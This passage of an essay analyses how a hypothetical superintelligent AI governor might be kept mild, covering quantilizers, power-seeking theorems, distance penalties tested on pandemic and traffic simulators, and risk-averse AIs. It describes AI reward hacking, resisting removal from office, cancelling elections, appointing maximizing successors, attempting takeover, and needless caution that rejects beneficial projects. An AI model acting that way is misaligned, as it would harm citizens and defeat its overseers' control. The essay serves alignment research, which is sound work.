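| A separate draw for each power, q = 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Maximizer | Certain | 1,000,000 |

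Inspectors who audited the three fields separately would correctly find no hidden harm in any one of them.

The assumption of independence is optimistic. A real government that takes emergency powers is more likely to disarm its rivals as well. Suppose it does so one time in five, and then adopts mass surveillance one time in two. The base probability of all three is now 1 in 1,000. Separate draws could raise the chance of emergency powers to 1 in 10 and make the other two certain to follow, so the chance of all three would also be 1 in 10. A single draw would keep it to 1 in 100. Quantilizing each decision separately multiplies the danger by less than before, but only because the base probability is so much higher.

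### One draw for the whole programme

Drawing a complete programme at once keeps every combination within the original bound. For decisions spread over many years, the governor would have to draw a complete decision rule, which specifies what it will do in every circumstance. This would make it much less selective, because a 0.1-quantilizer would have only 3.3 bits of selection for everything it will ever decide.

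Suppose a programme consists of a thousand independent decisions, each scored on the same bell curve, and the programme's score is their sum. Drawing each decision from its own top tenth raises each score by 1.75 standard deviations on average. Drawing the whole programme from the top tenth of programmes raises the total by an average of 1.75 times the total's standard deviation, which is about 32 times that of a single decision (the square root of a thousand). Spread over a thousand decisions, that gain is about 0.055 standard deviations each, or 3 percent of what separate draws achieve. Citizens might therefore have trouble distinguishing a governor that draws whole programmes from the human governments it imitates.

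Separate but very mild draws would be worse still. To keep the overall factor at ten, the governor would need a q of about 0.998 for each decision, which would discard only the worst 0.2 percent of options in each field and gain about 0.007 standard deviations per decision.

The designers could instead use one draw for decisions that might combine and separate draws for the rest. Emergency law, the police and the army clearly belong together, and bridge inspection can probably stand alone. This protects only against combinations that somebody thought of. For example, phone records and school enrolment look unrelated, but someone could use both to find the children of dissidents. Grouping decisions by date has a similar gap. If the governor draws a new programme every five years, it could acquire one of the three powers under each of three programmes, and the combined chance would be back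 at 1 in 1,000.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) describes a setting in which an agent can keep selecting year after year without the multiplying factor. An MDP, or Markov decision process, models a world that moves among states with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the agent's action. Kosoy's agent receives a known reward but also incurs an unknown penalty that depends on the states it passes through. The designers know only a limit on the base's expected total penalty.

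Since nobody knows which states carry the penalty, the worst case is that all of it falls on the state with the highest ratio of the agent's visits to the base's. A good guarantee therefore requires limiting that ratio. If human governments spend one year in fifty under emergency rule, a governor with a limit of ten could spend at most one year in five under it, however many separate decisions led to it.

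Kosoy shows that the best decision rule of this kind can depend only on the present state and the date. If the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, the rule doesn't need the date either. An algorithm can find the rule in polynomial time, so in this setting quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than maximizing.

Whether this protects against the three powers depends on what counts as a state. If the description of a state lists the powers the government holds, then holding all three at once is a state, and the governor can spend at most ten times as much time in it as the base does. If the harm depends on something the description omits, such as which judges resigned ten years ago, the limit doesn't cover it. The designers could include the country's entire history in the description, but each state would then record everything the governor had done, and the governor would again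 have to spread a few bits over all its decisions. So quantilal control is most useful where a government's present condition is enough to tell how much harm it is doing.

### Different routes to the same error

The quantilizing agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which draws from the states above a reward threshold, relies on false rewards being rare. In its simplest form it visits every state before it draws one, and then stays there. Let f be the fraction of states with false rewards, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 1 − √f, the agent's average true reward falls short of the best possible by at most

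1 − (1 − √f)².

If one state in a thousand gives a false reward, the shortfall is at most 0.06. The proof assumes that high true rewards are common and that the agent can reach any state and remain in it. A governor can't visit every state before choosing one, because that would include states such as civil war. Countries also don't stay in one state for long.

An agent that has to keep moving between states must choose among decision rules. The paper explains how picking at random among the highest-scoring rules can fail. If one state gives a very high but false reward, and many routes lead in and out of it, most of the top rules may collect their reward there. The agent then chooses at random among different ways of making the same mistake. For example, a governor might find a hundred programmes that reduce measured poverty, all by lowering the median income. Taylor's bound still holds,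 but a collection with so many such programmes is a dangerous base to choose from.

The paper's more general agent avoids this in three steps:

1. It estimates the average reward of every fixed decision rule, and how much of that reward comes from each state.
2. It selects rules that get their rewards from separate sets of states. Every state in a set has to contribute at least a minimum share.
3. It picks a state at random from all the sets together and follows the rule to which that state belongs.

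A rule with many sources of reward is therefore more likely to be drawn, and a single false state can spoil only one rule. For a governor, this would favour a programme whose score came from modest gains in health, wages, housing and schooling over one whose score came entirely from a single very high figure.

The guarantee weakens if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states. The paper also calls the agent unsuitable for practical use because of the data and computation it needs. The proof assumes that, under any fixed rule, the agent's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started, so it doesn't cover mistakes from which a country never recovers.

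The experiments used a grid of 25 squares. One false square gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and between one and four goal squares gave a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard method that maximizes observed reward, spent almost all its time on the false square and averaged a true reward of about 0.01 to 0.03. The quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 with four goal squares. With only one, their averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.38, and the lowest came from the threshold the formula recommends for a grid of this size. The formula assumes plentiful high rewards, which a grid with one goal square lacks. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent makes a lucky or unlucky choice and keeps to it.

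The paper leaves open what happens when the agent's own actions affect which rewards are false. A governor that can rewrite the definition of poverty, for example, is in this position.

### Whether a mild governor appoints a mild successor

All these limits apply to the governor's own choices. But a governor also founds agencies and signs contracts, and it may eventually choose its successor.

A decision procedure is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would approve of continuing to use it, and reflectively stable if the agent would also refuse to switch to another. Arbital classes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer can approve either a satisficing or a maximizing successor, because both may pass its threshold.

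The argument goes back to Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). For any utility function U, a maximizer of U always takes the action with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. In general, then,

E[U, if a maximizer of U is in charge] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer is in charge].

If a satisficer has some plan that meets its target, it can usually also meet the target by turning itself into a maximizer, unless others would punish it for doing so. This exception could matter to a governor, since a general strike against a maximizing treasury might lower the score.

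The post's title overstates the result, because the inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer is allowed, not that there is a reason to do it. But a governor that preferred whichever acceptable option took the least work might well delegate, since "minimize poverty" is a much shorter instruction than an 800-page reform of housing benefit. Arbital points out that even a sufficiently intelligent human who meant to make only a reasonable effort would at some point find it easier to build an AI to do the work.

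A delegate needn't be superintelligent to maximize something when the governor doesn't. Suppose the governor pays a contractor for every household that moves above the poverty line. The contractor will try to maximize its fees, so it will look for households just under the line and ignore the poorest, who cost more to help.

A ban on building optimizers would be hard to write. Arbital observes that even a thermostat forces part of the world towards a target, and governments use many similar devices, such as formulas that raise pensions with prices. A governor limited to tools no more complicated than a pocket calculator could hardly govern. Arbital suggests counting a delegate's optimization as the agent's own, so that a mild agent could build an equally mild one but not a stronger one. How to measure a delegate's optimization remains an open problem, and Heitzig's aspiration-based design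 doesn't remove it. A governor built to that design would have no reason to hand over to a successor that overshoots its target range, but it might hand over to one that maximizes the chance of landing inside the range.

### What stops a quantilizer from doing the same

A quantilizer has some protection against putting a maximizer in charge, because human governments rarely do so. In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky describes quantilizing as possible progress towards reflectively stable mildness, because a quantilizer isn't indifferent between remaining a quantilizer and becoming a maximizer. He gives no proof of this, and the bound alone doesn't establish it.

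A quantilizer ranks possible successors by the proxy, and a maximizer will usually rank first, so the only protection is that maximizers are rare in the base. Suppose the base gives human cabinets a probability of 90 percent, quantilizers 9 percent and maximizers 1 percent. If maximizers score highest and quantilizers next, the top tenth consists of all the maximizers and all the quantilizers, and a 0.1-quantilizer has a 10 percent chance of appointing a maximizer. If each quantilizing successor later faces the same choice, there is less than an even chance that the governor is still mild after seven successions.

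Proposals to hire a maximizing AI might become common in legislatures once companies sell such systems. If the base probability of such a proposal were 1 in 10, a 0.1-quantilizer could choose it with certainty. The governor might also assemble a maximizer from ordinary-looking parts, such as a forecasting office, a procurement system and a rule that the treasury must fund whichever plan scores highest. Choosing these parts in separate draws would multiply the chance of getting all three, as it did with the emergency powers.

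### Leaving office

Even a governor that stays mild may be hard to remove. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal decision rule that avoids deactivation. A switched-off agent cannot bring about outcomes that depend on its running, and for most objectives the best outcome is one of those. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many other ways of choosing, including satisficing and quantilizing.

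Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man, in which going left means death and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. A governor at the end of its term might face a similar choice. Leaving leads to one outcome, while staying lets it choose between two, such as a country with high taxes or one with low taxes. An objective can assign scores of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways. Leaving scores highest in two of them, second in two and lowest in two.

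| Score for leaving | Maximizer's chance of staying | Chance of staying for a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes scoring at least 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A quantilizer with q = 2/3 and a uniform base, in which every option is equally likely, behaves exactly like this satisficer. Under some objectives mildness makes the governor less determined to stay, and under others less determined to leave, but the average across objectives doesn't change.

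The general theorem covers any method of choosing between a small set of outcomes and a larger one. Turner and Tadepalli call a method retargetable if, whenever it favours the small set, there are n ways of swapping scores between outcomes that would each make it favour the large set. Swaps that start from different assignments of scores must also never produce the same assignment. Each assignment that favours the small set therefore has n others of its own that favour the large set, so among all rearrangements of an objective's scores, at least n times as many favour the large set as favour the small one. If leaving office allows one outcome and staying allows 99, n is 99.

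For satisficing and quantilizing, the result requires a finite set of options, and the large set has to contain n copies of the small one. The satisficer also has to choose with equal probability among all options above its threshold, and the quantilizer's base distribution has to be uniform. The copies could be hard to find in practice. When a governor leaves office, what follows is uncertain because other people decide it. To copy that option, the governor would need options within its own power that were uncertain in the same way.

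"Most" here refers to rearrangements of the scores, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that a particular governor will refuse to leave office. The theorem also holds for a method that ignores the objective and picks an outcome at random, and for one that always seeks the lowest score. Designers don't assign scores at random, and they could give a high score to leaving on schedule. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. But if designers don't know what their proxy omits, the theorem is a reason not to count on the governor being willing to leave.

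How easily a system can be retargeted also depends on its ability. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning method called DQN never leaves the first room, whatever rewards the designers assign to items elsewhere, so nobody can retarget it towards the other rooms. A method that explores better can learn to leave. Likewise, a governor that can't work out how to rig an election won't rig one under any objective. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable.

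### How the base changes the result

The quantilizing result applies only to a uniform base, which no sensible designer would give a governor. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that it also holds for other bases in which every option in the large set is at least as probable as every option in the small set. A base drawn from well-behaved democracies does not meet this condition, because leaving after a defeat is far more probable there than any particular way of staying.

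The ordinary quantilizer bound shows how much the choice of base matters. Suppose there is one way to leave office and 99 ways to stay. With a uniform base, a 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top ten options, so it has at most a 10 percent chance of leaving, whatever its objective. Now suppose the base is drawn from human governments, and that they leave 99 times in 100, with the 99 ways of staying sharing the remaining 1 percent. The 0.1-quantilizer then has at most a 10 percent chance of staying, again whatever its objective. A good base therefore does more to get the governor out of office than mildness alone.

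A base with more monarchs and generals would undo this. If governments in the base refuse to leave one time in ten, a 0.1-quantilizer can refuse every time. Even a rare refusal becomes likely over enough elections. If the base probability is 1 in 1,000, the quantilizer's chance of refusing is at most 1 in 100 per election, but its chance of refusing at least once in 50 elections is up to about 40 percent.

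The designers could remove outright refusal from the base, since no value of q can raise a probability of zero. Removing everything else that keeps a government in power would be harder. Ordinary governments postpone local elections, redraw district boundaries, appoint friendly judges and change who may vote, and a governor could do all of these in separate draws. It would be safer for people to keep the election timetable, the courts, the armed forces and the choice of successor outside the governor's control.

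## Penalties for departing from existing policy, tested on simulated pandemics and traffic

Quantilizers are hard to build. Developers who want an AI to stay near human conduct usually let it maximize instead, and charge it for straying. They start from a reference decision rule, such as one that imitates past governments, and train the AI to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(π, U) − λ · D(π, π_ref).

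Here π is the AI's decision rule, J(π, U) is the average proxy score it earns, π_ref is the reference rule, D measures the distance between the two rules, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. With λ = 0 the AI is an ordinary maximizer, and with a very large λ it copies the reference. A chatbot that optimizes for high ratings without such a penalty eventually produces nonsense. A governor with the penalty could still adopt an unusual programme, but only if it raised the proxy score enough to outweigh the penalty.

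### Distance between actions and distance between societies

The usual penalty for chatbots compares actions. At each step it measures how differently the new and existing policies would act in the AI's current situation, normally as KL divergence, and it adds up the differences.

Small differences in how a governor acts can add up to a different society. Suppose that each week a human government has a 1 percent chance of imposing a lockdown if none is in force, and a 10 percent chance of lifting one that is. The country will spend about 9 percent of its time locked down. Now suppose the governor has a 2 percent chance of doing either. Its behaviour differs from the human government's by one percentage point in ordinary weeks and eight in lockdown weeks, yet the country spends half its time locked down.

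Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show the same effect in a simulated diabetes patient. An agent that saves money by giving slightly less insulin than the reference at each step stays close to it in its actions, while the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalize distance between occupancy measures. An occupancy measure records how much of its time an agent spends in each situation s taking each action a:

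μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γᵗ · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a}].

The sum runs over time steps t, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps slightly less weight. In the lockdown example, the share of time under lockdown rises from 9 to 50 percent, and a distance between occupancy measures reflects the full increase.

Their preferred distance is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref.

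The χ² divergence is the ratio of how often the agent visits a situation to how often the reference policy does, averaged over the situations the agent visits, minus one. For the lockdowns, it is about 2. The χ² penalty increases with the average ratio, whereas Kosoy's quantilal control limits the largest ratio.

The two kinds of distance are equal for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, because its answer cannot affect which prompt comes next. A governor's decisions, however, largely determine the situations it will face later. Penalizing occupancy distance also helps when the proxy omits something. For example, if the description of each situation includes how many people are lonely, the penalty discourages the governor from making loneliness much more common than it was under human governments, even though the proxy gives loneliness no weight.

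### What a correlated proxy guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true objective over the situations the reference visits. They then prove a limit on how badly an agent can do, provided it never enters a situation that the reference never enters:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Both gains are improvements over the reference, measured in standard deviations of the reference's results. The formula also gives the right weight for the distance penalty, λ, which should be √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy score. The theorem allows hidden costs to be negative, so the uncounted benefits that weaken Taylor's guarantee don't weaken this one.

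Suppose the governor makes a single choice of programme and proxy scores follow a bell curve. A 0.1-quantilizer then gains 1.75 standard deviations on the proxy, and its χ² divergence from the base is 9. The formula guarantees a true gain of about half a standard deviation if the correlation is 0.9, but no gain if it is 0.8.

Penalties on action distance have no such theorem. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any way of measuring and scaling that distance, in some environment an agent can improve its penalized score while doing worse than the reference policy on the true objective.

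The guarantee's weak point is that the designers have to know r. They could estimate it by asking people to judge the true value of a sample of past programmes and comparing the answers with the proxy scores. In the earlier example of a thousand programmes, one of which has a hidden harm of 1,000, the correlation is between 0.65 and 0.7, depending on where the harmful programme ranks. But a sample of 50 programmes has a 95 percent chance of missing the harmful one, in which case the designers would find a perfect correlation and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

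### The city that locked down too early

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes the experiment that most resembles a governor whose objective omits a cost. Agents managed a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, with a population and infection rates modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent saw test results, but not the true number of infections, and raised, lowered or kept the level of social distancing rules on a five-stage scale. The true objective combined public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy left out political cost.

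The agents were neural networks of different sizes, and size was the main measure of capability. Larger agents scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. The true score fell abruptly at a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this drop a phase transition, and nobody extrapolating from the smaller agents would have expected it. When the researchers gave the agent better information by increasing random testing in the population, its proxy score stayed about the same and its true score fell slightly.

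The larger agent had learned to impose restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but people had to accept strict rules while few of them could see anyone ill. The larger agent governed well on health and the economy, so whether it failed depends on how much unpopularity matters. Many people would call this good government if citizens only grumbled and later saw that the early lockdown was right, but there would be real harm if they stopped obeying or rioted.

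The traffic experiment had a less debatable result. The agent controlled a few cars among many human drivers, and its reward was average speed, a proxy for commute time. Smaller agents merged from a slip road onto the highway, but larger ones stopped on the slip road and stayed there. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the highway, which outnumbered those on the slip road, didn't have to slow down.

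Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty proxies across four environments, and five of them lowered the true score. In the pandemic simulation, a proxy that included health but gave it too little weight did not lower it.

### Copying governments, then improving on them

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalties on the same pandemic simulator and a similar traffic simulator. For the pandemic, they trained a reference network to imitate a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that real governments used against COVID-19. For traffic, the reference imitated a standard model of human driving. Each agent began as a copy of its reference, then trained on the faulty proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the penalty strength that worked best for each method. Rewards are negative because they count bad outcomes, so numbers closer to zero are better.

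| Method | Pandemic | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | −12.26 | −2,280 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −29.57 | −57,380 |
| Action distance, KL | −12.20 | −1,330 |
| Action distance, χ² | −12.29 | −1,290 |
| Occupancy of situations, KL | −10.24 | −1,340 |
| Occupancy of situations, χ² | −10.68 | −2,180 |
| Occupancy of situations and actions, KL | −11.73 | −1,250 |
| Occupancy of situations and actions, χ² | −11.17 | −1,150 |
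| Trained on the true objective | −2.65 | −930 |

Without a penalty, both agents did far worse than the people they initially imitated. Every penalty prevented this at its best setting. In the pandemic simulation, only the agents with occupancy penalties did better than the reference policy, while those with penalties on action distance matched it.

The best penalty achieved about 84 percent of the gain that an agent got from training on the true objective in traffic, but about 21 percent in the pandemic. Managing a pandemic is much closer to what a governor would do, and there an agent that had to stay near what governments had already done could not get most of the possible benefit.

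Making the penalty too weak did far more harm than making it too strong. In the pandemic simulations, the KL penalty gave a true reward between about −10.2 and −11 for any λ from 0.012 to 1.2. At λ = 0.006, the median fell to −58.08, twice as bad as with no penalty, although results varied widely between runs. Traffic results also dropped sharply. With the best penalty, reducing λ to a quarter of its ideal value changed the result from −1,150 to −54,350. The χ² penalty was less sensitive in the pandemic simulations, where a twentieth of its best strength still came within half a point of the reference.

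A designer who is unsure should therefore choose a λ that seems too large. But Laidlaw and colleagues found the best λ by looking at the true reward, which a governor's designers couldn't do.

### Training against the worst plausible objective

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (April 2026) try to train an agent without access to the true reward. They still assume that this reward has correlation r with the proxy over the reference policy's behavior, and they treat every reward that fits this description as a candidate. Training alternates between finding the candidate on which the agent's current policy does worst and adjusting the policy to do better on that candidate. They call the method max-min.

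The worst candidate has an exact formula. If x is the agent's gain on the proxy, in standard deviations, its true gain in the worst case is

r·x − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − x²).

The newer bound is the highest valid bound that uses only r, x and χ², so it is at least as good as the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues. But both are positive exactly when x² exceeds (1 − r²)·χ², so the newer bound gives a better estimate of a guaranteed gain without guaranteeing one in any additional cases.

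It also allows a comparison with quantilizing. Suppose the harmful programme ranks first among the thousand, so that r is about 0.65, and the designers know r and the average and spread of the true values. The best choice of probabilities then guarantees a true value of about 67. The quantilizer, whose designers know that hidden costs are never negative and average 1, guarantees 86. The guarantee based on correlation is weaker because a correlation is compatible with many more patterns of harm and benefit.

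Liu and colleagues also built a linear version, which assumes that the true objective is a weighted sum of features on a known list, so the worst case can change only the weights. In the pandemic, the list contained infections, the level of restrictions and how abruptly the restrictions changed, but not political cost. The next table compares their agents with the occupancy penalty from Laidlaw and colleagues, which relies on a second network to estimate how often each rule visits each situation. Liu and colleagues tested this penalty with the original training schedule and with much longer training for the second network.

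| Method | Pandemic, proxy | Pandemic, true | Traffic, proxy | Traffic, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −12.01 | −12.01 | 1,474 | −1,004 |
| Occupancy penalty | −10.61 | −12.84 | 1,543 | −666 |
| Occupancy penalty, longer training | −11.06 | −11.06 | 1,501 | −799 |
| Max-min | −11.01 | −11.01 | 1,547 | −750 |
| Linear max-min | −5.93 | −9.90 | 1,522 | −675 |

The traffic figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because even the reference policy's score is different. In the pandemic simulation, the original penalty did slightly worse this time than copying governments, so its earlier success seems to depend on details of training.

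The true pandemic reward is the proxy minus the political cost, so the difference between the two columns is each agent's political cost. It is zero for the reference and for max-min. The linear agent had the highest political cost, about 4 points, but still had the best true reward because it did well on everything else. An agent can thus neglect a value completely and still do better overall than the others, if the neglected harm is small enough.

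That result depended on this particular political cost. When Liu and colleagues looked for the worst weights on a list that did include the political feature, max-min did almost as well as before, while the linear agent did worse. Max-min protects against any mistake in the weights, but not against mistakes in the list itself. A governor would have the same weakness if its designers tried to list everything they cared about and asked it to be cautious only about the relative importance of the items.

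### A guarantee below zero

Max-min is supposed to protect against the worst case, and in the pandemic simulation it did this much better than the occupancy penalty. At r = 0.7, the setting that Liu and colleagues chose, the worst-case reward was −63 for max-min and −292,000 for the occupancy penalty, measured in standard deviations with the reference at zero. Even the best guarantee for the pandemic therefore allowed the agent to do 63 standard deviations worse than the governments it was meant to improve on, so someone who cared only about the worst case would have copied the governments instead.

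A perfect max-min agent could never fall below zero, because it could always copy the reference, so the shortfall comes from the training and not from the theory. Training also seems to explain another odd result. When Liu and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.6 or less, which should make an agent more cautious, its true pandemic reward fell to between −13 and −19, below the reference's −12. They attribute such losses to excessive caution, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a very cautious agent would stay near the reference and score about −12.

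The average results are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights, including weights on the political feature, and scored every agent on each set. Max-min had the highest average over a wide range of correlations, and the reference had the lowest. This suggests that the method is likely to do well if the true objective is typical of the candidate set, but its performance on an unusually unfavorable objective remains unproven.

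### A price is weaker than a cap

A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores. However far a programme outscores the others, a 0.1-quantilizer makes it at most ten times as likely as the base distribution does. By contrast, a high enough score can outweigh a penalty for departing from existing policy.

For a single choice with a KL penalty, the best decision rule multiplies each programme's reference probability by exp(U/λ), where U is its score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose suspending elections has a reference probability of one in a million, every other programme scores 50, and λ is 10. If suspending elections scores 100, the governor does it about once in 6,700 choices. If it scores 150, the chance is about 2 percent, and if it scores 200, about 77 percent. The quantilizer's chance never exceeds 1 in 100,000, whatever the score. Designers could make the penalty safer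 by capping the proxy score, which would limit how high any exploit could score.

They could also limit the distance itself, but equal distances do not give equal protection. In the next table, the reference probability is again set at one in a million, and each governor may go exactly as far from the reference as a 0.1-quantilizer does.

| Limit on the governor | Largest chance of suspending elections |
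|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1 in 100,000 |
| χ² of at most 9 | 3 in 1,000 |
| KL divergence of at most 3.3 bits | 1 in 5 |

KL divergence is permissive because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The χ² divergence grows with the ratio itself, so Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to be better at keeping agents away from behaviour that is very rare under the reference policy. Neither penalty puts a ceiling on any single programme. An agent with either penalty may also choose the same option every time and lose the protection that Carey found in a random draw.

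The weakness that Cohen and colleagues found in learned imitations makes this worse. Suppose a parliament would never suspend elections in a famine, and the reference probability of one in a million comes only from the imitation's uncertainty about what the parliament would do. The KL limit in the table would then let the governor suspend elections one time in five, and its policy would still officially count as close to the parliament's.

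The penalty also does not build up as the conduct continues, because the imitation predicts each step from the steps before it. Once the governor has suspended one election, the imitation starts to predict that it will suspend the next. The governor therefore incurs most of the penalty at the beginning, and continuing adds almost nothing. An occupancy penalty has the same flaw if its reference is an imitation of this kind, though the initial penalty is far larger with χ².

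### From simulated cities to real ones

The mathematical results carry over to a superintelligent governor better than the numbers from the simulations do. In any setting where decisions affect later situations, small changes in action can lead to a very different society, so the governor's designers should measure how far a new policy departs from the existing one by the situations the new policy brings about.

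In all these experiments the researchers knew what the proxy left out, because they had removed it themselves. They could put political cost back to measure an agent's true performance, and Laidlaw and colleagues used that knowledge to choose λ. A governor's designers could do something similar with the values they know. For example, they could delete loneliness from the proxy, raise λ until the governor stopped making people lonely in simulation, and repeat this with other values. They would then have to hope that harms nobody has thought of respond to the penalty in the same way. The results from Liu and colleagues give reason to doubt this, since one agent neglected political cost and performed better, while the agent without a penalty in the earlier experiments performed far worse than the governments it had copied.

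The simulated citizens catch a disease, and their behaviour follows the level of restrictions, but unlike real citizens they don't vote, sue the city, bribe an inspector or move away. A formula, rather than their actions, determines the political cost. These experiments therefore barely test the causal and adversarial forms of Goodhart's law, in which people respond to what the government does.

The agents were also weak. The pandemic network in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments had two layers of 128 units, and the agent could only raise, lower or maintain the setting of one instrument. It couldn't propose a law that no government had considered, or persuade the public that an early lockdown was their own idea. A superintelligent governor could do both, and many of its options would not appear in the reference. The theorem applies only if the governor avoids those options. Enforcing this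 requires the network that compares the two rules to detect unprecedented situations, and Liu and colleagues suspect that theirs sometimes failed to do so, even in a simulated epidemic.

Pan and colleagues found the sudden failures in agents without a penalty. Still, a more capable agent can usually find a higher score at the same distance from the reference, so a λ that restrains today's governor may be too small for its successor. If the penalty were as sensitive as those in the traffic experiment, designers would need to retest λ before deploying each more capable version of the governor.

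## Risk aversion and explicit doubt about values as alternatives

A governor could also be cautious without comparing itself to past governments. It would still maximize, but its designers would change the objective. They could make very large gains count for less, account for uncertainty about each policy's effects, or have the governor weigh several objectives that might be the true one. If any of these changes dealt with hidden harms, the designers would not need lotteries or thresholds.

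### An AI that would rather take payment than rebel

The proposal to make large gains count for less comes from work on bargaining with AIs that have the wrong goals. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill ask how people could pay such an AI not to attempt a takeover. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and has an even chance of succeeding, it will want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs to have diminishing returns instead, ideally with the utility function

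u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α sets how quickly extra dollars lose their value. Utility never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes. With α = 0.01, the AI prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe, and people could buy its cooperation for about ten cents a day.

The deal works only while the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill concede that an AI almost sure of winning would rebel anyway. A governor is close to that position, because it already runs the treasury that would pay it and the police who would stop it.

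Their proposal also concerns the AI's own resources. They point out that hedge funds pay risk-averse traders in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money, and that people could do the same with AIs. A governor that is careful with its own wealth could therefore still be reckless with the country's. To make it careful about policy, its designers would have to apply the function to the proxy score, which Thornley and MacAskill don't propose.

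### The same function applied to policy

Suppose the governor can either expand cash benefits, which will certainly raise its proxy score by 80 points, or reorganize the economy around a new industry, which has an even chance of raising the score by 200 points or not at all.

| Policy | Linear utility | Concave utility, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash benefits: 80 points for certain | 80 | 0.551 |
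| New industry: even chance of 200 or 0 | 100 | 0.432 |
| New industry: even chance of 1,000,000 or 0 | 500,000 | 0.500 |

A governor with linear utility chooses the new industry, while one with concave utility chooses the cash benefits, even if the industry might bring a million points. Concave utility does protect against one kind of error. If a faulty forecast includes an absurdly large gain that is far from certain, the governor won't choose that option just because the gain is so large.

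But suppose a third policy will certainly score 100 by moving people to cities with higher wages, and will also do 60 points of harm that the score doesn't count, because many of them will be lonely. The cash benefits do no such harm. The concave function still ranks the third policy above the benefits, 0.632 to 0.551, although the policy's true value is 40 and the benefits' is 80. Any utility function that rises with the score ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as the score does. Curvature changes only the governor's choices between gambles, so it has less effect the better the governor can forecast, and a superintelligent governor would presumably forecast very well.

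Curvature can also make a governor's choices worse. Under this function, a loss of 500 points has a utility of −147, while no gain has a utility above 1. A governor would therefore reject a policy with a 99 percent chance of any gain, however large, and a 1 percent chance of losing 500 points. Thornley and MacAskill imagine a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare and tries to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of an even worse future. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximization. A governor's job would be much like welfare maximization, so its designers would at least have to bind it by rules and laws.

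Elections are another problem, because their results are uncertain. Suppose an election will produce a government that scores either 120 or 60, with equal probability, and the governor can cancel it and score 88 for certain. With linear utility, the governor holds the election, because the expected score is 90. With concave utility, it cancels the election, because cancelling has an expected utility of 0.585, compared with 0.575 for holding it. Thornley and MacAskill discuss a similar motive for takeover, the wish to reduce long-run variance, and think that slightly higher pay would easily outweigh it, but nobody is in a position to pay a governor more.

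This caution also doesn't average out over many decisions. Suppose a thousand towns each offer the governor an independent project that is equally likely to gain 200 points or lose 100. Accepting them all would gain about 50,000 points, with practically no chance of an overall loss. A governor with α = 0.01 rejects every project, and would reject all thousand as a package. Thornley and MacAskill count this consistency as an advantage, since the AI can't reason its way out of its caution by considering the long run, but it needlessly denies the towns a large gain.

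Designers might do better to apply diminishing returns to each good separately. Suppose health and housing matter equally, but the designers mistakenly give health a weight 10 percent too high. A governor with a linear objective and 100 units to spend puts everything into health. If its objective uses the square root of the spending on each good, it spends about 55 units on health and 45 on housing, close to the correct even split. Diminishing returns can therefore make an error in the weights fairly harmless. They don't help if the designers leave a good out of the objective entirely, because the governor still spends nothing on it.

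### Whether training can make an AI risk-averse

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Risk-Averse AIs* objects that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any chosen preferences. If people learned how to make one risk-averse about paperclips, the commenter argues, they could presumably also stop it from wanting paperclips. Thornley and MacAskill answer that risk aversion is easier to teach than good values. For any gamble, trainers can calculate which choice the utility function favours, so they can reward the right answer every time, which they can't do for a goal like "govern well".

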